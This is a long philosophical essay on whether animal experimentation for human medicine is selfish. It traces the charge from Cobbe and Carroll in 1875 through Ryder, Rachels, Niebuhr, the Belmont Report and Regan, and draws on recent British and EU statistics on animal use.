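# Is It Selfish to Harm Animals for Human Medical Gain?

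## The accusation of selfishness and the trade it is aimed at

Animal experimentation is the use of living animals in scientific research and testing. In medical work, scientists give animals diseases, drugs, operations or altered genes to learn how bodies work and to find treatments for people. Much of this work consists of harmful non-therapeutic experiments, which harm the animal and are not meant to benefit it. For example, a mouse may be implanted with a tumour in an experiment whose benefits, if any, go to future patients.

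Critics have called this trade selfish since at least 1875. A selfish person pursues their own good and gives others' interests less weight than they should. Species selfishness is the same fault in a group, where humans benefit themselves by giving too little weight to the interests of other species. Defenders reply that sparing people from disease is about as good a reason for causing harm as anyone could have. Few on either side deny that causing animals pain needs justification. The two sides disagree over how much an animal's interests count, and over whether a large enough benefit can make up for harming a creature that gains nothing from it.

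### The animals and what happens to them

British law defines a "regulated procedure" as one carried out on a living vertebrate or cephalopod (the group that includes octopuses and squid) for a scientific or educational purpose that may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a properly inserted needle. Scientists carried out 2.54 million of these procedures in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). This was the lowest total under the present law, which dates from 1986. About 1.22 million procedures consisted only of creating and breeding genetically altered animals, mostly mice. The other 1.32 million, or 52%, were experiments. Mice were used in 56% of the experiments, fish in 16%, birds in 10% and rats in 9%. Cats, dogs, horses and monkeys, which have extra legal protection, were used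 in about 1%.

The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026) gives the newest count for the European Union and Norway, 7.97 million animals used for the first time in 2023. That is 9.6% fewer than in 2018. Mice were 44.6% of the total and fish 34.7%. The total also includes 8,352 dogs and 4,392 monkeys and other primates. The trade is now mostly in mice and fish, whereas the Victorians who began the argument wrote mainly about dogs.

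These totals overstate the trade because some of the research is meant to benefit animals of the same kind. The Commission classes 64% of Europe's 5.74 million research uses in 2023 as centred on humans and 34% as centred on animals, often farmed fish. The gain is also often indirect. More than half of the British experiments were basic research, which aims to understand how living things work and may or may not lead to a treatment. Another 26% were applied research on diseases, and 19% were tests that regulators require, such as safety tests for new drugs.

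Scientists must also report how badly each animal fared.

| Severity | What the animal went through | Home Office, experiments in Great Britain, 2025 | European Commission, all uses in the EU and Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | Less than the harm of a needle | 17.2% | Included in mild |
| Mild | Slight or passing pain, then a quick return to normal | 49% | 51.9% |
| Moderate | A marked disturbance that did not threaten life; most surgery under anaesthetic with pain relief afterwards | 28.9% | 36.3% |
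| Severe | A major departure from normal health, such as a long disease that leaves the animal needing help to feed | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Non-recovery | The whole procedure under general anaesthetic, from which the animal never woke | 4% | 3.1% |

The gap between the British 1.3% and the European 8.7% does not show that British researchers are kinder to animals. The Commission warns against comparing even its own member states on severity, since a country that does a lot of toxicity testing will report more severe uses than one that mostly trains students. The British figure also varies, and was 3.4% a year earlier. The European percentage still represents 703,461 severe uses in a single year, including 88,292 in basic research on the nervous system.

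The grades cover only the procedure, so they leave out the stress of transport and of life in a cage. They also do not count a painless death, so a mouse that has one blood sample taken and is then killed without distress is graded as mild. People who think that killing a mouse wrongs it, however gently it is done, will find the table far too reassuring.

### The exchange of 1875

Painful experiments on live animals were becoming common in British physiology in the 1860s and 1870s. Opponents called all such experiments vivisection, though the word literally means cutting the living. In February 1874 The Spectator's *Vivisection* attacked a new laboratory handbook for students. The handbook included directions for fitting a guinea pig with a tube that drained its bile, after which the animal would live for about a week. The reviewer thought physiologists' basic assumption was that any substantial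 good to humans takes precedence over any amount of animal pain, and called this a "diabolical doctrine".

That was an opponent's summary. The same review quotes a more careful rule from Michael Foster, one of the handbook's contributors. He held that an animal's pain or death is unjustified if it brings humans no benefit, or if humans could have had the same benefit without it. This rule forbids needless harm but sets no limit on the pain if the benefit is real and there is no gentler way to get it. The reviewer had understood Foster correctly on that point.

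The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Charles Darwin's best-known defender, told Frances Power Cobbe in a letter that he would willingly give up any number of dogs to save a single person, as the philosopher Alison Stone reports in *Frances Power Cobbe and the Philosophy of Anti-Vivisection*. Cobbe, who led the British campaign against vivisection, answered this way of thinking in an April 1875 article, "The Moral Aspects of Vivisection", reprinted in *The Modern Rack* (1889). She did not name Huxley there, but wrote that vivisectors would "sacrifice a hecatomb of dogs" (a hecatomb is a mass sacrifice) to spare a man the smallest pain, and she called their principle "Race Selfishness".

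By "race" Cobbe meant the human race, though she deliberately echoed the word's other sense. She had described the abolition of slavery as the moment when white people's sympathy crossed the barrier of race, and in Stone's reading she saw the same fault returning with new victims. She admitted that people naturally feel rather more for a suffering man than for a suffering horse, but she could find no moral reason to prefer the pain of a thousand horses to the pain of one man. If pain is bad because of how it feels, and a horse feels it too, it should not matter whose pain it is.

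Some of her opponents tried to supply the reason. The surgeon James Paget held that animals do not feel pain as acutely as people do. Cobbe replied in 1882 that scientists' own accounts of animals in pain were evidence against him. She added that experimenters choose species whose bodies work like ours, since the results would otherwise be of little use to medicine, and that such similar bodies should feel pain in similar ways. Her second point is a good reply to the claim that dogs feel nothing, but a weaker reply to the claim that they feel somewhat less, because a dog's circulation can resemble a man's more closely than its experience does.

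Two months after Cobbe's article, the *Fortnightly Review* printed *Some Popular Fallacies about Vivisection*, a list of thirteen fallacies by Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The fourth is that humans are infinitely more important than other animals, so preventing even the slightest human suffering justifies any amount of animal suffering. Carroll thought few people would dare to avow "a selfishness so hideous as this". He also accused scientists of inconsistency for treating man as the monkey's twin brother when they taught evolution and as a different order of being when they wanted animals for experiments.

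Carroll thought humans were free to kill animals painlessly without giving any reason, and he asked for a justification only for causing them pain. His rule was that preventing suffering in a human does not justify inflicting a greater amount on an animal. This rule could allow many experiments, including most of those that British scientists now report as mild, provided that they prevent human suffering worse than the suffering they cause.

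Huxley's critics ran together views of quite different strengths. Huxley spoke of saving a human life, and the physiologists of the *Spectator* review required a substantial human good. Cobbe and Carroll attacked the claim that preventing the smallest human pain is enough to justify harming animals, which is the easiest of these views to refute and which, as Carroll conceded, hardly anyone says aloud. Someone can reject that claim with contempt and still side with Huxley about the dogs. Huxley's view needs its own answer, and its weak point is the phrase "any number", which implies that no amount of suffering in dogs could ever count for as much as one person's life.

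The *Spectator* reviewer and Carroll also asked why the reasoning should stop at the human species. The reviewer could not believe it right to do to an animal what everyone would think wicked to do to a mentally disabled person or the worst criminal, if the animal suffered as much. The last fallacy Carroll attacked was that vivisection would never be done to humans. He imagined anatomists claiming condemned criminals first, then incurable patients, then paupers in hospital.

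Huxley did not think his opponents were serious. Early in 1875 he told Darwin that there was a much better case against hunting, shooting and fishing than against physiology, and that he was counting on the fox-hunters in the House of Commons. Cobbe answered this sort of comparison by saying that one offence does not excuse another. In June the government appointed a Royal Commission on animal experiments. The Society for the Protection of Animals Liable to Vivisection's *Statement* lists Huxley and Richard Holt Hutton, an editor of the *Spectator*, among the commission's seven members. Parliament passed the Cruelty to Animals Act in 1876, and it remained the basis of British law on animal experiments until 1986. Cobbe thought the Act so weak that she gave up on regulation and campaigned for a complete ban.

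### Ryder's leaflet and the word "speciesism"

In 1970 Richard Ryder, a British psychologist who had worked in animal laboratories, gave the charge its modern name in a leaflet he circulated in Oxford. He coined the word "speciesism", modeled on "racism", which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Critics use the word for a prejudice, but some defenders of animal experiments have accepted it as a fair description of their view. Cobbe had drawn the same parallel with race in 1875. Stone suggests that Cobbe's arguments may have reached Ryder through the National Anti-Vivisection Society, which Cobbe had founded and Ryder belonged to.

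Ryder's leaflet addressed the argument that possible benefits to our own species justify mistreating others. He granted that this argument may be fairly strong when suffering is unlikely and the chance of helping medicine is high. But even then, he wrote, it is speciesism, and therefore a "selfish emotional argument" rather than a reasoned one.

The two halves of that judgement are in tension. If slight suffering and a probable cure make the argument stronger, then the argument rests on a comparison of harm with benefit as well as on emotion. That comparison can favour the experiment even when the mouse's pain counts in full, and it is then hard to see whose interests the experimenter has discounted. Ryder could answer that choosing the mouse as the victim already discounts its interests, since nobody proposes to do the same thing to a person for the same benefit. His complaint would then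 be about who bears the harm, and no improvement in the ratio of harm to benefit would resolve it.

### Fairness and total benefit

The dispute divides here into two routes, and both the attack and the defence can take either. One route judges the trade by its total benefit. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total balance of good over harm, with everyone's good and harm counted alike. This includes the principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that like interests count alike, whoever has them. Under this principle, a pain can't be given a lower value because a mouse has it. But the mouse need not be treated as if it were a person. It lacks some human interests, such as finishing a novel, and if Paget was right that animals feel less pain, then their smaller pain may count for less.

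Suppose that an experiment gives 1,000 mice a month of pain, and that the resulting drug spares 10,000 people a month of equally bad pain that nothing else could have prevented. A utilitarian who counts human and mouse pain equally approves. If instead the experiment hurts 10,000 mice and spares 1,000 people, the same utilitarian objects. To approve of the second experiment on grounds of total benefit, one has to count a person's pain as more than ten times a mouse's, and the critic may then ask what justifies that weighting. No multiplier, however large, gives Huxley's answer about the dogs, because the pain of enough dogs would still outweigh the benefit to people.

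The other route is to ask whether the trade is fair to those it harms. The usual argument appeals to a moral right, a protection against harm that a larger benefit to others does not automatically override. If mice have such a right, both versions of the invented experiment may be wrong, regardless of how many patients they would help. Cobbe also took this route. She refused to discuss whether usefulness could justify torture, and observed that robbery and infanticide had been useful too. Defenders of the trade can also argue from fairness, by holding that only beings with a certain moral status have such rights. Moral status is how much, and in what way, a being's interests or rights count for its own sake.

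Carroll does not fit neatly on either side. He compared amounts of suffering, as a utilitarian does, but the fifth fallacy on his list is the idea that one may add up the pains of different individuals. He said the only fair comparison is between one individual and another. By that rule, ten thousand patients' mild headaches could never justify one dog's agony. But one patient's agony might justify mild pain in any number of dogs, because each dog's pain would be compared with the patient's separately. That conclusion is closer to Huxley's position than Carroll would have liked.

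A defender may also appeal to partiality, giving extra weight to some individuals because of their relation to oneself. Few people call a father selfish for feeding his own daughter before a stranger's. One of the main disputes is whether belonging to the same species justifies partiality in the same way.

Someone who argues from total benefit is open to the accusation of selfishness if they discount animals' interests, and someone who argues from fairness is open to it if they claim a protection for humans that they deny to animals without good reason. Judging the accusation therefore requires answering several questions, and their order matters because an early answer can settle the case or change what the later questions are about.

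1. What would make the trade selfish, when pursuing one's own good is often perfectly innocent?
2. Does the experiment treat the animals unfairly, whatever good comes of it? A judge who says yes, and who thinks that no benefit could excuse the unfairness, can stop here.
3. If benefit can justify harm, does the medical gain outweigh the animals' suffering? Regulators put a version of this question, called harm-benefit analysis, before they license a project.
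4. How likely is the gain, and could researchers get it without animals? Cobbe was already pressing this in 1875.
5. Would the same people accept the experiment if its subjects were humans with similar mental capacities? This is the substitution test, and it is the *Spectator* reviewer's challenge in a modern form.
6. If they would refuse, does the bond between members of one species justify the difference?
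7. How far can the judges trust their answers, given that every one of them belongs to the species that stands to gain?

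## Deciding what would make the trade selfish

Self-interest is concern for one's own good, and most of it harms nobody. In *What Is the Line Between Self-Interest and Selfishness?*, published in Chicago Booth Review, John Paul Rollert, who teaches business ethics at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a man who loses weight because diabetes runs in his family. The man does it mainly for himself, and his friends congratulate him. Rollert also retells an eighteenth-century quarrel about whether self-interest deserves any blame.

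In 1705 the Dutch physician Bernard Mandeville published a satirical poem about a thriving beehive in which every trade runs on greed, vanity and cheating. He later expanded it into *The Fable of the Bees*, which he used to argue that private vices bring public benefits. Adam Smith accused him of treating everything people do as selfish, complaining that by Mandeville's standard "there is vice even in the use of a clean shirt". Rollert concludes from this dispute that calling an act self-interested describes its motive, while calling it selfish passes a moral judgement on it.

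Rollert finds that almost none of his students think it selfish to want a clean shirt, but almost all object to wanting a $250,000 shirt spun from gold with ruby buttons. Some object to the vanity, some to the waste, and others say the money could have fed or housed poor people. Only the last objection concerns people the buyer has neglected.

Wanting to be cured of a disease is self-interested but not selfish, like wanting a clean shirt. If animal experiments are selfish, the selfishness has to lie in harming the animals for the patient's recovery.

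### The judgement inside the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him, and the other pushes somebody else onto it to save himself. We think only the second is selfish, although his wish to stay alive is as innocent as anyone's. Some people say everyone is selfish because everyone does what they most want. By that standard, the two soldiers are equally selfish. Their claim is then true of every possible action, so we learn nothing about any of them from it.

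Critics of animal experiments say we act like the second soldier when we use a mouse to protect ourselves from disease. The cases are alike in that the mouse did not volunteer and others survive because it dies. But we readily condemn the soldier because we already agree that he had no right to use another man's life that way. Had he thrown his rucksack onto the grenade, nobody would object. Had he thrown a dog, people would disagree about whether he acted selfishly because they disagree about what he owed the dog.

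The American philosopher James Rachels defined selfish conduct as ignoring other people's interests in circumstances where one ought not to ignore them. Because the definition includes "ought", nobody can apply it without first deciding which interests deserve attention. Rachels also argued that what a person wants matters more than the pleasure of getting it. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his essay "Egoism and Moral Skepticism", someone who acts on a wish for other people to flourish is unselfish in doing so, even if it makes them happy.

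Simplified versions of Rachels' view can leave out the "ought". Lander University's teaching notes, *Rachels, "Humans Are Not Always Selfish"*, give the formula that wanting something for myself makes my action selfish. They also list buying a car and brushing one's teeth as self-interested acts that are not selfish, so the formula can't be right without the condition that I am neglecting somebody I ought to have considered.

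Critics who argue that animal experiments are wrong because they are selfish have the argument backwards. To show that the experiments are selfish, they must first show that experimenters give the animals too little weight, which is most of what they wanted to prove. Cobbe had the order right in 1875, when she based her charge of "Race Selfishness" on a separate argument that a horse's pain matters. The charge still adds an explanation for the neglect, which is that we profit from it.

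### Selfishness without blame

Some researchers use "selfish" without judgement. *Study finds people expect others to mirror their own selfishness or generosity* (Yates, 2023) defines selfishness as a tendency to act in one's own interests without regard for the effect on others. It reports on experiments with short games in which one player's gain is another's loss. This definition works well for games, where everybody agrees that the other player's money counts as much as one's own.

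Defining selfishness as gaining something at a cost to others, without regard for them, does not settle whether animal experiments are selfish. If we drop the words "without regard", humans are plainly selfish towards laboratory mice, but so is anyone who accepts a job that another applicant wanted, so calling someone selfish is not necessarily a criticism. If we keep those words, most experimenters can deny the charge, because they give anaesthetics and record how much each animal suffers. But a landlord who evicts a family in January and pays for their taxi has also shown some regard for them, and he may still be selfish. We therefore need to ask whether experimenters show enough regard for the animals.

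The novelist Ayn Rand used "selfish" as praise. In *The Virtue of Selfishness* she complained that the word's popular meaning is a "package-deal" that ties concern for oneself to trampling on other people. She meant to praise a person who pursues his own interests while respecting other people's lives and rights, and New Ideal, which the Ayn Rand Institute publishes, discusses what to call such a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* tests her view on a teacher who inflates grades to save herself trouble. A follower of Rand would condemn the teacher for defrauding her employer and students.

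Rand approves of selfishness only when it doesn't violate other individuals' rights. Someone who uses her idea to argue that animal experiments are selfish but not wrong still has to show that they don't violate any rights the mouse may have. Rachels would have asked a similar question, whether the experimenter ignores interests that deserve attention.

### Motive, act and rule

People call motives, acts and rules for weighing interests selfish. A motive concerns whose good a person is trying to bring about, an act concerns what the person does and how it affects others, and a rule for weighing interests fixes how much each party's good counts when somebody has to choose. A dentist who treats her patients carefully so that they will come back has a self-interested motive, but she treats them fairly. A man who steals one neighbour's savings to pay for another's operation wants nothing for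 himself, but he still gives the first neighbour less than he owes him.

An official can follow a selfish rule and still make the right decision in a particular case. In the invented experiment, 1,000 mice suffer to spare 10,000 people. An official who thinks a mouse's pain matters a hundredth as much as a person's would approve it, and so would one who counts the pains equally. The first official's rule may be selfish, but judged by total benefit, her decision is right. Her rule leads her to the wrong decision when 10,000 mice would suffer to spare 1,000 people, which she would approve and her colleague would refuse. So proving that scientists follow a selfish rule is not enough to prove that any particular experiment was wrong.

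#### The researcher

Defenders of animal experiments often begin with the researcher's motives, as they did in 1875. The tenth fallacy on Carroll's list is that hunting has a selfish motive, pleasure, while vivisection has an unselfish one, the good of humanity. Carroll had spent much of his time on scientific work, and he thought the public too ready to believe in the pale, overworked scientist who labours only for mankind. Science can become as fascinating as sport to someone with a talent for it. Hard work doesn't prove an unselfish motive either, since a miser will go without food and sleep to add a gold coin to his hoard. Carroll said that curiosity would explain scientists' behaviour as well as benevolence would, but he did not accuse any individual scientist of acting only from curiosity.

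He was right that long hours are poor evidence of benevolence. But if the two motives explain the behaviour equally well, his argument doesn't count against the scientists either. The psychologist Daniel Batson later found a way to separate such motives, by removing the selfish reward and seeing whether people still help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Batson gave people who felt strong empathy for someone in distress an easy way to escape their own discomfort without helping. They helped just as often, and the same was true when they believed that nobody would know what they had done. Some people may have doubted that leaving the room would really make them feel better, but the results are hard to explain if all helping is selfish.

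We can apply the same method to a scientist who works on animals by asking whether she would be pleased if a rival laboratory found the cure first, or if somebody invented a technique that needed no animals and made her skills useless. If so, she has the motive her defenders claim. If the news would make her miserable, she is somewhat like Carroll's miser. Most scientists probably have both motives, and it isn't shameful to want credit for curing a disease.

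The wish to help patients, however pure, takes no account of the mouse. A researcher who gives up her evenings for strangers is not selfish on her own behalf, but she may still be following a rule that gives the mouse too little weight. This is another reason Carroll's tenth fallacy is a fallacy, and I think it is a better one than the miser example. The critics were asking whom the scientist is willing to hurt, and the defender has only told them whom she wants to help.

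Carroll also thought that the chief evil of vivisection was its effect on the operator, whose sympathies died away as his selfishness grew. He thought surgeons were in less danger because they hurt a patient to help that same patient. He accepted that evidence should settle this, but his own was thin. He relied mainly on a newspaper report of students mimicking the cries of dogs during a demonstration, and on a remark about what bullfighting had done to the Spanish.

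#### The patient

A patient who takes a new drug is acting for her own good, and few people would blame her for that. Her act is also hard to criticise because the animals in the safety tests died before she got her prescription, and refusing the drug would not save them. Her purchase does help to pay for future tests, but her share is tiny, and she may have no other treatment. Her beliefs may be more open to criticism. If she thinks that no number of mice could matter as much as her migraine, that view is selfish whether or not she ever takes the drug.

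Smith thought self-interest often does good by accident. In a passage quoted in Lander University's *Psychological Egoism*, he says the rich care only for their own convenience, but share their produce with the poor by employing thousands of people. Similarly, a patient's spending may help other patients by making it worthwhile for a company to develop more drugs. But this benefit spreads through buying and selling, so it doesn't reach laboratory mice, which have nothing to sell.

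#### The voter

Voters choose rules directly, since a vote to permit animal experiments is a vote for a way of weighing animals against people. A voter's motive may be unselfish, for example if he is healthy and thinking of other people's sick children.

But that sort of generosity requires little sacrifice from him. The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended a cautious form of egoism, which holds that people seldom act unselfishly, and usually do so when their sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when the gain goes to their family, friends or favourite causes. The kindness of a voter who supports animal research fits this description, because the animals make the sacrifice rather than the voter.

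A voter who wants to ban animal experiments has a similar problem. Carroll believed that thousands of people would give up their own chance of relief from pain if it depended on hurting innocent creatures so badly. Someone who makes that choice for herself is generous, but a healthy voter who makes it for everyone also gives up other people's chances, and she can't take credit for their sacrifice. Her best answer is that if animals have a right to be left alone by researchers, patients were never entitled to relief that depends on hurting them, so losing it isn't a sacrifice.

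#### Humanity as a whole

Laws, budgets, licences and habits shape how we use animals in medicine. Many people made them over a long time, and few ever asked how much a mouse should count. Humanity has no motives of its own, so the word "selfish" fits these rules better than it fits any mind behind them, which makes it harder to say who is to blame.

### Whether unselfish people can make a selfish group

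The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave the best-known argument that a group can be selfish even when its members are not. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he held that an individual may live by moral rules, even to the point of self-sacrifice, while a society cannot. Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist* quotes him on "the selfishness of human communities", which he thought inevitable. He was thinking chiefly of nations. A patriot gives up his own comfort for his country, which uses what he gives to pursue its interests against other countries. The more unselfish its citizens are, the more a country can use in this way.

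In medical research, a donor may give money she could have spent on herself, a volunteer may take the first dose of an untested drug, and a scientist may turn down a better-paid job. All three are generous to other people, but their generosity doesn't reach the mice used in experiments, and much of it supports those experiments. So unselfish people can together maintain a practice that gives outsiders too little.

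Whether we should call the practice selfish is less clear. The donor gains almost nothing, and the people who benefit are mostly strangers to her. If she gives animals too little weight for the sake of strangers, she is more like a man who robs one neighbour to help another than like a miser. Calling her selfish means stretching "one's own good" from herself to her family, her nation and eventually eight billion people, and the phrase loses some of its meaning. Cobbe's phrase and the term "species selfishness" both allow for this by naming the group. Even if a defender shows that the ordinary word fits badly, the critic can call the practice unjust instead and keep the whole complaint.

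Even a thoroughly selfish person has reason to keep promises and avoid theft, because other people can refuse to cooperate with him or can hit back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reason disappears when the other party can do neither. Niebuhr's nations can retaliate, so even a selfish nation has a motive to treat its neighbours decently, but mice can't, so most of their protection has to come from people who care about them or think they deserve it.

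In 1876 Parliament limited what British scientists could do to animals, although humans stood to gain from the experiments and animals had no vote. That is a difficulty for anyone who takes Niebuhr's "inevitable" strictly. His claim is easier to defend as a prediction that moral concern will usually lose to group interest. Even if that prediction is right, it doesn't excuse anyone who puts group interest first.

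### The argument that humans cannot help it

A bolder defence is that humans can't avoid putting humans first, because all our values are human values and it makes no sense to ask us to judge from any other point of view. If this were right, the accusation of selfishness would fail completely, since we don't blame people for not doing what they could not do.

Richard and Val Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), replied that the argument has the same structure as the old claim that everyone is selfish. They wrote mainly about the environment, but their point applies equally to laboratories. By chauvinism they meant treating those outside one's own class as substantially inferior without sufficient justification, so the word, like "selfish", already contains a judgement. Here is their comparison of the two arguments in plainer words.

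| | Why everyone must be selfish | Why humans must favour humans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People always act on their own preferences | Values depend on the preferences of those who do the valuing |
| Key step | A person's preferences always reflect that person's interests | The valuers' preferences always reflect the valuers' interests |
| Further premise | None needed | The valuers are human |
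| Conclusion | People always act in their own interests | Values depend on human interests |

The key step fails in both columns for the same reason. My preferences are mine in the sense that I have them, but it doesn't follow that they are all about me. A parent can prefer her child's happiness to her own, and a human being can prefer that a whale live even though whale meat would be useful. The Routleys gave resistance movements and environmental campaigns as examples of groups whose members put something else above their own advantage. People who campaign for laboratory mice are a closer example, because if they succeed, some of them may lose a drug that would have helped them.

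A believer in universal selfishness can reply that the campaigners enjoy helping mice, or would feel guilty if they did nothing, so they are serving their own interests after all. The Routleys answered that this stretches "interests" to cover anything a person cares about. The conclusion is then true, but it means only that people value what they value, which gives nobody a reason to prefer a human to a mouse. If "interests" kept its ordinary meaning of advantage, the conclusion would matter, but the key step in the argument would be false. College of Charleston's *Rachels, Ch 5*, another set of teaching notes, finds the same mistake in the individual case, where people confuse the goal of an action with the good feeling that comes from reaching it.

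The philosopher David Hume argued against the view that all human action is selfish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that animals are plainly kind to one another, and asked how anyone who admits this could deny that humans can be kind too.

The Routleys refuted the strong claim that nothing except human interests could ever matter to us. They also rejected the weaker view that humans should always come before other animals because of their species. They imagined a boat with one place left, and said they would give it to a wombat that had lived a decent life rather than to Adolf Hitler. This is a good objection to "always", but it depends on Hitler's crimes, and few patients have committed crimes like his. Neither argument refutes the more modest claim that most people naturally feel more for humans than for mice, which Cobbe herself admitted. People can resist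 this tendency, as the campaigners show, but whether they should depends on whether species loyalty can be defended, which is a separate dispute.

### When a trade is selfish

A trade is selfish only if it meets four conditions.

1. The people who make it or permit it are pursuing their own good, or the good of a group they belong to.
2. Somebody outside the group bears a cost.
3. The people making the trade give that outsider's interests less weight than they owe them.
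4. They are capable of weighing those interests properly and acting on the result. We don't call a baby selfish for crying at night.

Experiments that harm animals to find treatments for humans plainly meet the second condition, and they meet the first if we accept that a species can have a good of its own. They also meet the fourth unless the argument from inevitability works. People disagree about whether they meet the third. A utilitarian will be satisfied if the experimenter has added up all the pains correctly, but someone who argues from fairness may say that the animal still got less than it was owed.

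The size of the harm does not determine whether an experiment is selfish. One experimenter may give an animal's severe suffering full weight and still cause it, because the disease she is studying is far worse. Another may give a rabbit a mild rash to test a new shade of lipstick, without considering the rabbit at all. The second is more clearly selfish, although the first caused more suffering.

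An experiment can also be wrong without being selfish. If a laboratory repeated a painful animal test every year out of habit, and nobody read the results or benefited from them, the test would not meet the first condition for selfishness, because nobody would gain from harming the animals. It would still be wrong, even by Michael Foster's rule against needless harm.

Finally, an honest factual mistake about animals is not selfish. If James Paget was wrong about how acutely animals feel pain, we could call him selfish only if he held that view because it suited him.

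## Asking whether the animals are treated unfairly

In *Is the use of animals in scientific research justified?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2005) wrote that people have gained medical benefits by harming animals, and that it is natural to worry whether this is fair. His worry would remain even if the benefits were much larger than the harm.

### Who pays and who gains

The complaint has five parts:

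1. Researchers harm the animal.
2. The benefit goes to others, usually people.
3. The animal did not agree to the exchange.
4. It will not share in the benefit later.
5. The people who stand to benefit make the rules.

Defenders can accept most of this. Stuart Derbyshire, a scientist who supports animal experiments, says that no experiment is in the animal's interest and that his colleagues are dishonest to suggest otherwise, as the philosopher Nathan Nobis (2012) reports in *Rational Engagement, Emotional Response, and the Prospects for Moral Progress*. There is also evidence for the fifth part. In 2002 the United States excluded most animals used in research, including the usual laboratory rats and mice, from its Animal Welfare Act. Lobbying by industries that profit from those animals was part of the reason, according to Ferdowsian, Johnson and colleagues (2019) in *A Belmont Report for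 Animals?*.

Any one of the five can be acceptable on its own. A firefighter gets burned for the sake of strangers, but she chose the job. A nurse hurts a baby with a needle without its agreement, but the baby benefits from the vaccine. Parents make the rules for their children, but mostly for the children's good. None of these justifications applies to a mouse with an implanted tumour.

Defenders often answer that the research does a great deal of good. Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who opposes the experiments, said in Aggarwal-Schifellite's interview *Book presents the case that animals are just as important as people* (2019) that she and her opponents are at cross-purposes when they give this reply. The size of the gain doesn't answer the complaint of unfairness, which already grants that somebody gains. Nobis makes the same point using the example of slavery, which certainly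 benefited slave owners.

But a tree that a builder fells for timber also fits the list. The builder damages it for other people's benefit and without its consent, and it gains nothing from the house built from it. Hardly anyone thinks this is unfair to the tree. The five parts describe an injustice only if the one harmed can be owed fair treatment, so the critics have to show that a mouse is more like the baby than like the tree.

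### The rules for human subjects

Medicine has also unfairly harmed some people to benefit others. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in poor Black men in Alabama without getting their informed consent. The researchers did not tell the men about penicillin when it became the standard treatment. Congress then set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which presented its conclusions in *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for the Protection of Human Subjects of Research* (1979), known as the Belmont Report.

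The commissioners named three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent from those able to give it and protection for those who are not. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, maximize benefits and minimize risks. Justice concerns who should receive the benefits of research and who should bear its burdens. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most research subjects were poor patients on public wards, while private patients got most of the improved care. To prevent this, the commissioners warned against choosing people because they are easy to find or manipulate. They also wanted adults to take risks before children did, and did not want researchers to rely on groups unlikely to benefit from the results.

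Laboratory animals are easy to obtain and manipulate, can't give informed consent, and seldom benefit from the research. Ferdowsian and colleagues therefore proposed extending the Belmont principles to them. Small children can't give informed consent either, but researchers increasingly respect a child's sustained refusal. To refuse in this sense, a child must be able to feel pain, anticipate it, and show that she wants it to stop, and many animals can do the same. Ferdowsian and colleagues add that a captive animal that stops struggling hasn't agreed to anything, since it may only have learned that struggling is useless.

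| | Adult human | Child | Laboratory animal now | Animal under the proposal by Ferdowsian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The subject | A parent, often with the child | Nobody, though a committee reviews the project | A human surrogate with no stake in the research |
| What a refusal does | Ends the subject's part | Usually ends it, unless the study offers a treatment unavailable elsewhere | Usually nothing | Ends the animal's part |
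| Serious harm for the sake of others | Rarely, and only if the subject clearly volunteers | Almost never | Common | Almost never |

The proposal would end nearly all harmful non-therapeutic experiments. Almost all the remaining research would be expected to help the individual animal, such as a trial of a new cancer drug in a dog that already has cancer.

Ferdowsian and colleagues reached this result by assuming that animals' interests have roughly the same moral weight as ours. They think the arguments for a higher human status have failed, but they mostly cite this claim rather than defend it. A reader who thinks a mouse matters much less than a child can accept every other step of the proposal and still reject the conclusion. The comparison with the Belmont Report is more useful against the weaker defence that researchers use mice because mice are convenient, since the Belmont commissioners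 ruled out convenience as a reason for choosing human subjects.

Scientific reasons can explain the choice of mice only if researchers have already ruled out using people. Breeders mate brothers with sisters for about twenty generations so that the mice in a strain are nearly identical, which makes it easier to see what a drug has done. Identical human subjects would be even more informative, but nobody proposes breeding them.

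Rules that protect people from untested drugs can also add to the burden on animals, because the drugs are tested on animals first. Under the Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, experiments on people should build on the results of animal experiments.

Some people think that researchers should never expose a child to more than minimal risk if the study offers that child no direct benefit, while others reply that this would prevent research that could help many future children. The Belmont Report leaves this hard case open, but it warns against losing substantial benefits as well as against harm, so it does not treat fairness as a reason to ignore the benefits.

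### Regan and the overcrowded lifeboat

The American philosopher Tom Regan thought that benefits are irrelevant when they depend on violating somebody's rights. He made the case in his 1983 book *The Case for Animal Rights*, part of whose preface is online (National Humanities Center, 2011). Regan started from our belief that it is wrong to use a baby or a severely disabled adult as a resource, so the right that protects them can't depend on intelligence or usefulness. He thought it depends on being a "subject-of-a-life", a creature with desires and memories whose life can go well or badly for it. Many animals are like this too. If the right depends on that, they also have it, and benefits to others can't justify harming them.

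In a shorter essay with the same title, Regan (1985) called for the total abolition of animal use in science. He objected to people who say they believe in animal rights but make an exception for important medical research. His view leaves some doubt about how many laboratory animals it covers, because he was surest about normal mammals at least a year old. Many laboratory mice die younger than that, and fish are even less certain. Regan gave doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt.

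Regan also discussed a lifeboat carrying four ordinary adults and a dog, all of whom will die unless one goes overboard. He said it would not be wrong to throw out the dog. The philosopher Peter Singer, a utilitarian whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) popularized the word "speciesism," found this hard to reconcile with a total ban on experiments. The two men debated the point in The New York Review of Books in April 1985.

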